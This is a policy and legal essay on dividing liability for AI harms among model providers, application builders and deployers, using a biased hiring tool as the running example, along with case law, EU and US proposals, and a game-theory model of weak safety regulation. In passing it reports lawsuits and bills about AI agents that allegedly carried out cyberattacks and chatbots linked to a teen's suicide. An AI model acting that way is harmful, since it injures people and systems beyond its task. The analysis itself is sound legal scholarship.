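Looking for individual faults has limits. Thompson accepts that a disaster can be far worse than anything its contributors did separately, and that the people who knew of a flaw often had no power to fix it. He therefore wants organisations to appoint people to watch for such flaws, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. A single organisation can do this itself, but A, B and C have no common management, so a legislature or regulator would have to assign the task.

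The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits the four barriers to accountability that she identified. Many hands is one, and the other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. A model provider could use all four to avoid accountability, for example by calling bias an inevitable feature of language models and pointing to the disclaimer in its terms.

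### Blame, compensation and prevention

People use "responsible" to mean different things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that they often confuse it with being legally liable. A company is to blame for a harm if it did something faulty that helped cause it. It has a duty to compensate if the law makes it pay, which can happen even when it isn't to blame. For example, an employer usually pays for an accident that its delivery driver causes at work, even if it trained the driver well. Cooper and colleagues note that society may hold a party accountable because it can afford to pay or can explain what happened.

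Because a duty to prevent harm concerns future harm, A should repair the model if B discovers the bias and reports it, even if nobody could have found the fault earlier. So even if A isn't to blame for what B built, that may be a poor reason to leave A out of governance.

A's failure to run its test is a cause of the harm even though B failed too. If either company had run its test, the applicant would have got her interview, so each failure is a cause in the sense that courts normally use.

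Blaming one company more for a harm does not require blaming another less. If two lifeguards both ignore a drowning swimmer, neither lifeguard's guilt is halved because the other also failed to act. People probably confuse blame with compensation, which does have a fixed total. The applicant can collect for her loss only once, so when one company pays more, another pays less.

A would be less responsible if it had warned B in writing that the model reacted to names and told B to withhold them. B would then bear most of the blame for ignoring the warning. Courts may also excuse an earlier party when someone else later commits a deliberate and unforeseeable wrong. But a supplier can't reasonably rely on its customers to catch a flaw it hasn't told them about.

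### Hilbert's five layers of choices

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to sort out these contributions. His 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* divides an AI system's life into five layers of human choices, as The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* explains:

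1. The objective, meaning what the developers reward the system for doing.
2. Training and alignment, including the choice of data and human feedback.
3. Deployment, including the intended audience, permissions and safeguards.
4. The user's instructions.
5. Care after deployment, such as monitoring and repairs.

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how the law should divide responsibility. In the hiring example, A makes most of the choices in the first two layers. B and C share the choices in the third, C's recruiters give instructions in the fourth, and all three companies have some work in the fifth. If B fine-tunes the model, it also makes training choices.

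The layers classify decisions rather than companies, which counts against exempting model providers as a class. A company can't escape questions about its training data by showing that somebody else chose how the model was used. But being on Hilbert's list doesn't make a company liable, since a court still needs evidence of fault and causation. The framework also doesn't calculate each company's percentage of responsibility.

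Hilbert admits four gaps: contributions along a supply chain are hard to separate, the evidence sits inside opaque systems, systems change after release, and lawsuits take years. To address the evidence problem, he suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless the company can show it took adequate care. This would change the law, which usually requires the injured person to prove carelessness.

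### Negligence

For a negligence claim to succeed, the defendant must have owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure must have caused an injury the law recognises. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports these requirements from a panel in Congress.

Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on its cost and the harm it would prevent. US courts sometimes use a formula under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a bias test costs A $300,000. Without it, A has a 5 percent chance of releasing a model that costs applicants $20 million. The expected harm is $1 million, so skipping the test is careless.

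The harm also has to be foreseeable, though a company need not have predicted the exact sequence of events. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, so a company can't use its AI's unpredictability as a defence. Researchers have published many studies of bias in résumé screening, so A would struggle to call a biased ranking unforeseeable, even though it could not have predicted this one.

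The applicant would probably have more trouble with the duty of care and the type of injury. Courts readily compensate people for broken legs and damaged cars, but they are reluctant to make a careless company pay a stranger for a purely financial loss, such as a lost interview. A patient injured by a faulty medical note-taker would have a much better case against A.

### Defective products and component parts

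Strict product liability requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. To decide whether a design is defective, many US courts consider whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo says that under current law, US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful. Injured people would then have to prove negligence.

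There is a special rule for companies that make parts of other companies' products. In the version that many American courts follow, a component maker is liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The component maker takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

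A valve is defective if it bursts at normal pressure, but not merely because an engineer installs it in the wrong machine. The valve maker normally doesn't have to study every machine its customers design. These limits on responsibility protect suppliers of general-purpose parts for much the same reason people give for exempting model providers.

The rule suits foundation models fairly well. A would not be liable merely because B used a good storytelling model for a job it couldn't do. A could be liable if the model were defective, but courts would have to decide what counts as a defect in a model with no single purpose. There is a strong case that a model is defective if it scores otherwise identical candidates differently because of their names. The case is harder to decide if the model does this only after B adds a careers page to its instructions.

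The second situation is riskier for A when it works closely with B. Ordinary technical advice usually doesn't make a component maker liable, but designing the hiring tool with B might. Like Colorado's knowledge test, the rule gives A some reason to avoid working closely with B, even though A's help might make the tool safer.

AI agents make the rule even harder to apply. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third's. The rule assumes that somebody chose the parts and assembled them. Here the first agent chose them while running, so a court would have to decide whether its developer counts as the assembler of a combination the developer never specified. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of these handovers, since otherwise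 nobody may be able to trace the fault.

### Google and the Character.AI app

The best-known test of the component rule for AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products.

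Garcia also sued Google, which did not sell the app. She alleged that Character Technologies' founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, and that Google had contributed money, staff and AI technology. The judge let her proceed against Google as an alleged component maker because she had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The judge also let her pursue a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies.

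At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google had supplied a defective component. The relationship Garcia alleged was also much closer than an ordinary sale of API access. The ruling doesn't give A much reason to expect that it would lose a similar case, but it shows that a supplier can't always get a case dismissed by pointing out that another company sold the product.

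Many of the other lawsuits against model companies don't test A's position, because they concern the companies' own products or conduct. Axios counts a dozen suits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or danger to the public. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks by its models, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If California wins, model providers will have to take more care in their own testing, but the case won't settle what they owe for a customer's hiring tool. Rossini argued in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2, 2026) that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

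### Workday as the employers' agent

US employment discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed claims to proceed on the theory that it was an agent of the employers who used its screening tools, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*. The agent theory depends on the employers having delegated their screening to Workday, so it would not cover a company that supplied them with only a spreadsheet.

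This reasoning applies easily to B but probably not to A. An agent agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. C handed its screening to B, whereas A never agreed to do anything for C and doesn't know that C exists. The applicant could argue that B passed the screening on to A's model, but that would stretch the idea of agency a long way. If A sold a ready-made "rank these applicants" service, the argument would be much stronger.

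California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to A, B and C, but each can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, including one of the other two, was more at fault.

Vanderbilt law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford defend a similar principle in a paper discussed in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. They point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, and that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without treating the system as a legal person.

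### Who pays when one company can't

If a court finds several companies liable, it must also decide how much each one pays. Under proportional liability, each company pays only for its own share of the fault. Colorado's new act mostly works this way. Under joint and several liability, one company may have to pay the full damages and then recover the others' shares from them.

The choice between proportional and joint liability matters most when one company can't pay. In the earlier example, where damages are $100,000 and B is bankrupt, the applicant loses B's $30,000 share under proportional liability. Under joint liability she loses nothing, but A, with only 20 percent of the fault, might have to pay the whole sum and could recover only C's $50,000. A compromise is to divide B's share between A and C in proportion to their fault, so that A would pay about $28,600 and C about $71,400.

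Joint liability protects the person who had no say in choosing the companies. The objection is that it encourages plaintiffs to look for the richest defendant, which in an AI case will often be the model provider, however small its part. The compromise seems fairer to A, but a court can use it only if it can work out each company's share. The case for joint liability is stronger when nobody can separate the contributions. Hilbert compares this to Superfund, the US hazardous waste cleanup law, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole site if the harm can't be divided.

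### What the applicant would have to prove

The table lists the main points the applicant would have to prove under American law in a discrimination claim against B and C and a negligence or product claim against A.

| Company | What the applicant has to show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C, the employer | C's selection method disadvantaged her group; C then has to show that the method relates to the job | C has the applications and interview decisions |
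| B, the builder | C delegated screening to B, and B's tool caused the disparity | B has its instructions to the model, its test results and rankings from many customers |
| A, the model provider | The model was at fault, A should have foreseen and prevented the harm, the fault cost her the interview, and the law compensates such a loss | A has the training and test records; B knows which version it used and how |

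The claim against C is the simplest because the applicant doesn't have to explain why the tool ranked her group lower. A claim against A requires her to separate the model's contribution from everything B added. She can demand documents during a lawsuit, but first she has to find out that A was involved and make allegations specific enough to survive dismissal. Even then, B may not have kept the old rankings, and A may have retired the model.

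An expert could help by testing the model on matched candidates, as Gao and colleagues did. But even clear proof that the model is biased might not win an individual case. In the earlier example, a tool recommends 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of an equally qualified group. It rejects 53 of every 100 people in the second group, and would have rejected 50 without the bias. If the bias only ever turned acceptances into rejections, it caused three of those 53 rejections. The chance that it caused this applicant's rejection is therefore only about 6 percent, and civil courts usually require more than 50 percent.

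Every rejected applicant in the group would face the same problem, even though A's model had harmed thousands of them. Discrimination law can handle this better because it lets people show a pattern across a group. A court could also award each applicant 6 percent of her loss, much as some courts award partial damages when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery. Otherwise, a regulator may be the only party able to act on the total harm.

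A claimant can sometimes prove fault even when the software is opaque. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. That works when the failure is obvious, but a single unfair rejection looks just like a fair one.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes several of these steps easier. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

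The directive treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the component's maker is liable together with the product's manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer integrated the component or authorised its integration. A model can be such a component, so if A's model caused B's medical software to injure a patient, the patient could claim the full amount from A or B. A would have a defence if the fault lay in the design of B's product or in instructions B had given A.

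Once a claimant has shown that her case is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. Contracts can't remove the victim's rights. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the product.

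These rules do almost nothing for the rejected job applicant. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination or a purely financial loss isn't enough by itself to support a claim.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to helping her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-based recruitment as an example of harm the directive would cover. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

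After this year's incidents with AI agents, some members of the European Parliament want to try again. One of them, Brando Benifei, was interviewed in October about the gaps left by the withdrawal for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss have also spoken publicly about gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act mainly gives regulators powers over companies, and it doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation.

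### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. Under the bill (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), an injured person could sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse. In the last case, the developer would be liable no matter how careful it had been, and even if it had no contract with the injured person.

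The bill has no separate rule for component makers. Its definition of an AI system covers software integrated into other software, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A would probably count as the developer of the model and B as the developer of the hiring tool. C, as a deployer, would be liable like a developer only if it substantially modified the tool or intentionally misused it. Otherwise the court would have to dismiss C, provided that the developer was available to answer the claim and able to pay.

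However, if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, C could have to pay in its place. C would then have a right to recover the money from the developer, but that right isn't worth much if the developer is bankrupt. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

One clause needs redrafting because it makes each company at fault "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct." Joint liability normally means liability for the whole harm, so a court would have to choose between the whole and the portion. The claimant could also ask a court to infer an unidentified defect from the circumstances if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. As with Lior's red light, this would help much more after an obvious failure than after a slightly biased ranking.

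The bill would let states adopt stronger protections, so companies would not get a single national standard, notes the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 uses many of the same ideas. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that the draft would impose joint and several liability on developers and deployers that both contributed to a harm. The draft also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so a lost job could qualify.

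The proposals of autumn 2026 respond mainly to AI agents that hack. On October 1, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The "had reason to know" standard is stricter than Colorado's actual-knowledge test. Both kinds of company could face criminal as well as civil liability.

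On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Both plans conflict with the White House's recommendation to protect developers from state penalties for a third party's conduct, and none of the three is law.

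### Making only the deployer pay

A legislature could avoid much of this complexity by making C alone liable. The applicant would know whom to sue and would not have to analyze anyone's model. C chose to automate its hiring, benefits from it and can stop at any time. Courts and tribunals already accept much of this reasoning. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

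Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that legal duties should follow from the decision to let a system act without human review. They observe that harm often comes from poor data, excessive permissions and weak oversight, and seldom from a single defective part. This is a good argument for holding C liable, but it doesn't excuse everyone else, because they also want the law to allocate responsibility explicitly where several parties are involved.

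Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 applies a version of the idea to doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. A developer would be immune from lawsuits over these professionals' use of its product only if it published a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. VentureBeat describes her reasoning as reciprocity, in which developers are open about their systems and professionals exercise judgment. A doctor who can read about a model's weaknesses and check its advice against her own training may well be the right person to hold responsible. But a recruiter who sees only a ranked list can't check much, and a published document won't help if the developer never tested for the flaw.

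Supporters of deployer liability can reply that C will demand guarantees from B, which will demand them from A. Mistral's Arthur Mensch made a similar argument about regulated builders. But small customers may lack the bargaining power to get such guarantees, and contracts often make the customer liable instead. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers now make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use such contracts to shift liability to small companies that can barely test or fix the model. It proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful systems.

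A legislature could still make C the first company to pay, so that the applicant had one clear defendant, and give C a right, which no contract could remove, to recover from A or B. C would need access to A's and B's test records to use that right. It would also need insurance or enough money to pay the applicant before recovering anything, which a small employer facing hundreds of claims might not have.

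## How companies respond when only one layer is regulated

A law that makes the employer or the toolmaker pay also affects what the model provider does, even if it never mentions the provider. Arthur Mensch of Mistral expected the effect to be good, because builders under legal pressure would insist on better models. Researchers can test this with game theory, by working out what each company would do if it pursued its own profit and expected the others to do the same. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) found in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* that a weak rule on application builders alone can leave products less safe than no rule at all.

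Laufer explains the idea in Fast Company Middle East using the example of a food-safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their large suppliers. The suppliers know that every restaurant will do a final inspection, so they may relax their own checks.

### The rules of the game

The published paper gives an AI product two qualities, performance and safety. A simpler version in the preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), has safety alone, and it is enough to show how the effect works. There is one model provider and one application builder. They play in this order:

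1. A regulator announces a safety floor for the provider, the builder, both or neither.
2. The provider invests in safety and hands over the model.
3. The builder adds more safety, or leaves the model as it is.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two companies split the revenue in agreed proportions.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. The formulas use these symbols:

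- β₀ is the safety of the model when the provider hands it over.
- β₁ is the safety of the finished product, which can't be lower than β₀.
- r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in.
- δ is the provider's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1. The builder gets the rest, 1 − δ.
- c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for the provider and the builder.
- θ₀ and θ₁ are the floors, the lowest values of β₀ and β₁ that the regulator allows.

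Each company's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own safety work:

Provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Builder's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each improvement costs more than the last. Both companies earn money from the safety of the finished product, but each pays only for its own contribution.

### An example with numbers

Let c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary, so a safety level of 0.50 is not a 50 percent probability.

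Suppose there is no rule. The builder moves last, so its decision comes first in the calculation. Each extra unit of safety earns it 0.5, while the cost of adding a little more is twice the amount it has already added. It therefore adds 0.25, however much the provider added. The provider's calculation is the same, so it also adds 0.25. The product's total safety is 0.50. Each company receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

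Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.40 for the builder alone, which is below the product's current level of safety. If the provider invests nothing, the builder has to bring the product from zero to 0.40 or leave the market. The provider then receives half of 0.40, which is 0.20, and has no costs, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule. The builder also receives 0.20 but spends 0.16, so it keeps 0.04, which is still more than it would earn by leaving. The product ends up at 0.40, less safe than it was before the rule.

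Laufer and colleagues call this regulatory backfiring, where a floor leaves the product less safe than no floor would. Without the floor, the provider would have no reason to stop investing, because a builder that received a model with no safety work would add only 0.25, and the provider would earn just 0.125.

In this example, the provider gains from investing nothing once half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which happens when the floor is above 0.375. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, but a floor of 0.50 or more can't, because any product on sale has to meet it.

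The table adds some stricter floors, calculated in the same way.

| Floors | Provider invests | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Builder 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Builder 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Builder 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Provider 0.30, builder 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
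| Provider 0.50, builder 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.60 on the builder alone makes the product safer. But the provider invests only about 0.05, just enough to stop the builder from quitting, and the builder makes no profit. The pressure on the provider that Mensch describes appears eventually, but in this example the provider invests more than it would with no rule only when the builder's floor is above about 0.93, nearly twice the unregulated level of safety.

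When its customer, the builder, faces a strict floor of 1.00 and the provider faces none, the provider earns more than twice what it earned with no rule. A model provider could therefore have a financial reason to support application-only regulation, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI or Mistral lobbied for that reason.

If only the provider is regulated, a floor of 0.50 raises safety to 0.75, but the provider pays for most of the improvement and the builder gets most of the benefit. With an equal split, the provider would quit before a higher floor could raise the product's safety much above 0.93.

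### Why floors on both can help both

In the last two rows of the table, both companies earn more with a rule than without one. This is surprising because a rule only takes options away from a company.

Each company ignores what its safety work earns for the other. The builder pays the full cost of each unit of safety it adds but keeps only half the revenue, so it stops before the pair's combined profit is as high as it could be. The provider does the same. They could promise each other to do more, but the builder moves last and would earn more by breaking its promise. The provider knows this, so it wouldn't keep its own. A floor on each company's safety makes the promises credible, and floors of 0.50 and 1.00 give the pair the highest total profit possible in this example.

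Laufer and colleagues prove that neither effect depends on these particular numbers. In the safety-only game, if each company gets some of the revenue, there is always a builder-only floor slightly below the unregulated level of safety that backfires. The provider loses almost no revenue by letting safety drop to that floor, but it saves a substantial part of its costs. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the provider's share of the revenue is larger. With the example's costs, it runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the provider gets 20 percent, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it gets 80 percent.

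They also prove that, for any such split, some floors slightly above what the two companies would have chosen raise both companies' profits as well as safety. The floors have to be well placed, because a token floor on the provider doesn't solve the problem. With floors of 0.05 on the provider and 0.40 on the builder, the provider would still cut its investment to the minimum and the product's safety would still end at 0.40.

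The published paper extends both results to cover performance as well as safety. Backfiring occurs in every game with squared costs where the companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation, provided that work on one doesn't make work on the other too much more expensive. The mutual benefit result needs an extra condition, because if safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, the market may already reward joint investment so well that slightly higher floors on both would not raise profits.

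### How well the game describes the AI industry

Laufer and colleagues describe their findings as existence results, which show what can happen, and warn against reading them as policy prescriptions. They did not measure the effects of any actual law. Any backfiring may also be small. When the companies could renegotiate the revenue split after learning about the regulation, regulation still backfired, but only for a narrow set of floors and with modest losses of safety. In the preprint's example, a floor of 0.49 led the companies to give the provider about 88 percent of the revenue, and safety fell only from 0.50 to 0.49. A wider range of floors produced mutual benefit.

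Several of the game's simplifications matter for the hiring tool.

In the game, safety is a single number, so the builder can make up for any safety work the provider skips. In practice, if A stopped testing how its model responds to different names, B couldn't repair the model. The effect on A's incentives depends on the regulator's test. B's tool might pass a crude test with the flaw still in it, which would be a worse outcome than any in the game. If a good test kept the tool off the market, A would lose a customer, so it would have a reason to keep testing.

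The game also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. A hospital probably would pay more for a note-taker that makes fewer mistakes. But C buys the hiring tool, and the rejected applicant bears the harm. If C paid nothing extra for fairness, A and B might not have invested in it at all, so a weak floor would have no investment to reduce. Backfiring is therefore a more serious concern where customers already pay for safety. Where the harm falls on outsiders, a weak rule on builders is more likely to be useless than harmful, unless employers are willing to pay for fair tools because they fear discrimination lawsuits.

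Enforcement is perfect in the game, so the provider can count on the builder to meet its legal minimum. In practice, inspectors miss some products. A provider that doubted its customers' compliance might keep investing to protect its sales. If it cut back anyway and the builder then cheated, the product could fall below the legal minimum.

The formal results cover one builder, whereas A has thousands of customers. A is unlikely to cut its general safety work because one state introduced a weak rule for hiring tools, since customers in medicine, law and publishing use the same model. It might cut safety work that it does only for hiring. The danger is greater if application-only regulation becomes the general policy and most of A's customers have to meet floors. A single floor for every sector can also be strict for some and weak for others. In an illustration in the preprint, three builders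 face the same floor and safety falls for two of them.

Finally, the provider in the game faces no lawsuits or bad press, and even a small risk of either could change the result. With the builder's floor at 0.40, the provider gains only 0.0125 by investing nothing, about 7 percent of its unregulated profit. A larger expected loss from liability or a damaged reputation would keep it investing. With a floor just under 0.50, the gain is close to a third of its profit, so the expected loss would have to be much larger. Excluding providers from liability is therefore more dangerous when lawmakers also set weak rules for builders.

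In the game, the builder can never make the model less safe. This simplification probably makes the game too optimistic, because fine-tuning can reduce a model's safety, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version of the preprint. A safety floor for the provider alone would not protect the public from that reduction.

There is little direct evidence from AI regulation on how much any of this matters, but the published paper offers two comparisons from other industries. In the 1990s, American courts found the internet service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while its rival CompuServe escaped liability because it didn't. The law discouraged care there, but the case is closer to Colorado's actual-knowledge test, which can penalise a provider for looking for problems, than to one company leaving work to another. The other comparison is Amazon's use of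 delivery contractors. Investigative reporters documented fatal crashes and the strict schedules and financial terms that Amazon imposed, while Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible. The Amazon case is much closer to the game, although nobody has shown that rules on contractors made Amazon invest less in safety.

### Strict rules and demanding customers

A supporter of application-only regulation can accept this analysis and still reasonably reply that the rules should be strict. A builder-only floor doesn't backfire if it is at least as high as the unregulated level of safety. In the table, a floor of 1.00 on the builder alone produces the same safety as floors on both companies. The two policies differ in who gets the money, which might not matter to someone who cares only about public safety.

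But the regulator would have to know how safe products would be without the rule, which nobody can observe once the rule exists. Legislatures also tend to start cautiously, perhaps by writing common industry practice into law, and in the game, floors set at roughly that level backfire. A builder with no profit would leave the market if it also had to pay for an audit that the regulator hadn't counted. With an equal split, a builder-only floor above 2.00 would drive out even a builder with no other costs, because the provider would no longer find it worthwhile to help.

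The other reply is that builders can demand safety by contract. B could agree to buy A's model only if A tests it for bias, shares the results and pays damages if they are false. In the example, an enforceable contract that held A to 0.50 and B to 1.00 would give each company 0.25, even with no floor on A. Such a contract isn't possible in the game, where the companies can agree only on how to split revenue. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of contract might do better.

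Such a contract depends on B's bargaining power. B needs to be worth keeping as a customer and able to switch to another provider's model that is good enough, without rebuilding its product. Large buyers can get better terms, as when Anthropic made an exception to its data-retention policy for certain enterprise customers. A start-up that signs up online usually has to accept the standard terms, even if they make it liable for the model's mistakes. However, Colorado voids some indemnities.

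A company that builds on a foundation model has to be able to check what it is buying. If it can't tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, it will not pay extra for the first, and it will find a supplier's promise of "reasonable testing" hard to enforce. A regulator faces the same difficulty, because a minimum standard for suppliers does little if nobody can measure whether they have met it. But a regulator can demand internal records and inspect them once on behalf of every customer, whereas each small builder would have to negotiate for access and pay for its own experts.

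Competition between providers would strengthen the builders' position. Laufer and colleagues think healthy competition could plausibly reduce backfiring, since builders would choose providers that had invested enough in safety. But competition can also make safety worse. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn that models firms racing to develop more advanced AI. Which effect is stronger may depend on what the firms compete for. A hospital choosing between two finished models can ask for safety tests, but it has little influence over a race to train the next one.

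### Prices and competition between builders

Builders also compete with each other, and the provider's prices affect that competition. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu model one provider that sells to two rival builders, such as two makers of legal assistants. The provider charges one price for fine-tuning its model and another each time a customer uses the result. The builders decide how much of their own data to use in fine-tuning, which determines the quality of their products, and then set their prices. Fine-tuning uses the provider's computing power and requires the builders to clean up their data.

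Regulators can strengthen price competition, for example by making sellers show full prices at the start of a purchase, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with Ticketmaster. But when the builders' prices fall, each builder earns less from a better product, so it uses less data in fine-tuning and quality drops. Qian, Mehra and Liu find that stronger price competition among the builders benefits consumers only if computing or data preparation is relatively expensive. Subsidies for computing, which several Chinese cities offer, benefit consumers only if those costs are relatively low.

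In this model, stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers. A regulator can encourage it by stopping companies from exaggerating what their products do, as the commission did with DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". In the model, such a policy raises the provider's profits and lowers the builders', even though it is aimed only at the builders' market. Stronger price competition can instead raise the builders' profits and lower the provider's, and in some cases it benefits the provider, the builders and consumers.

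The model leaves out minimum safety standards and harm to outsiders, so it can't confirm that weak safety rules backfire. It does show a second way that a policy for one layer changes incentives in the other. Its results may also become outdated quickly. As computing gets cheaper, promoting price competition may stop helping consumers, and subsidies may start helping them. The model assumes that builders fine-tune on the provider's servers, a service that OpenAI is closing.

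If employers can compare hiring tools only by price, B has little reason to pay for bias testing or a better model. Reliable test results that employers can compare would let B win customers with a fairer tool, giving it more reason to ask A for a fairer model.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The least cost avoider principle, which critics of a16z apply to model providers, seems to offer a way to choose a single responsible company. It assigns liability to the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If that party has to pay for the accident, it has a reason to take the precaution, and society doesn't pay for a more expensive one.

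The principle works well when any one of several companies could prevent the harm on its own. Suppose a fault in A's model would cause $1 million of harm. A could remove the fault for $100,000, or B could work around it for $300,000. Making A liable prevents the harm at the lower cost of $100,000.

Making only one company liable works less well when both have to act. Suppose instead that A could prevent $600,000 of the harm by spending $100,000 on its model, and B could prevent another $300,000 by spending $150,000 on its product. Neither can do the other's part. A prevents more harm per dollar, so it looks like the cheapest cost avoider. But if A alone is liable, it fixes the model and B has no reason to spend anything. A's $100,000 and the remaining $400,000 of harm add up to a total cost of $500,000. If both companies acted, they would spend $250,000 and leave $100,000 of harm, for a total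 of $350,000, which is $150,000 less.

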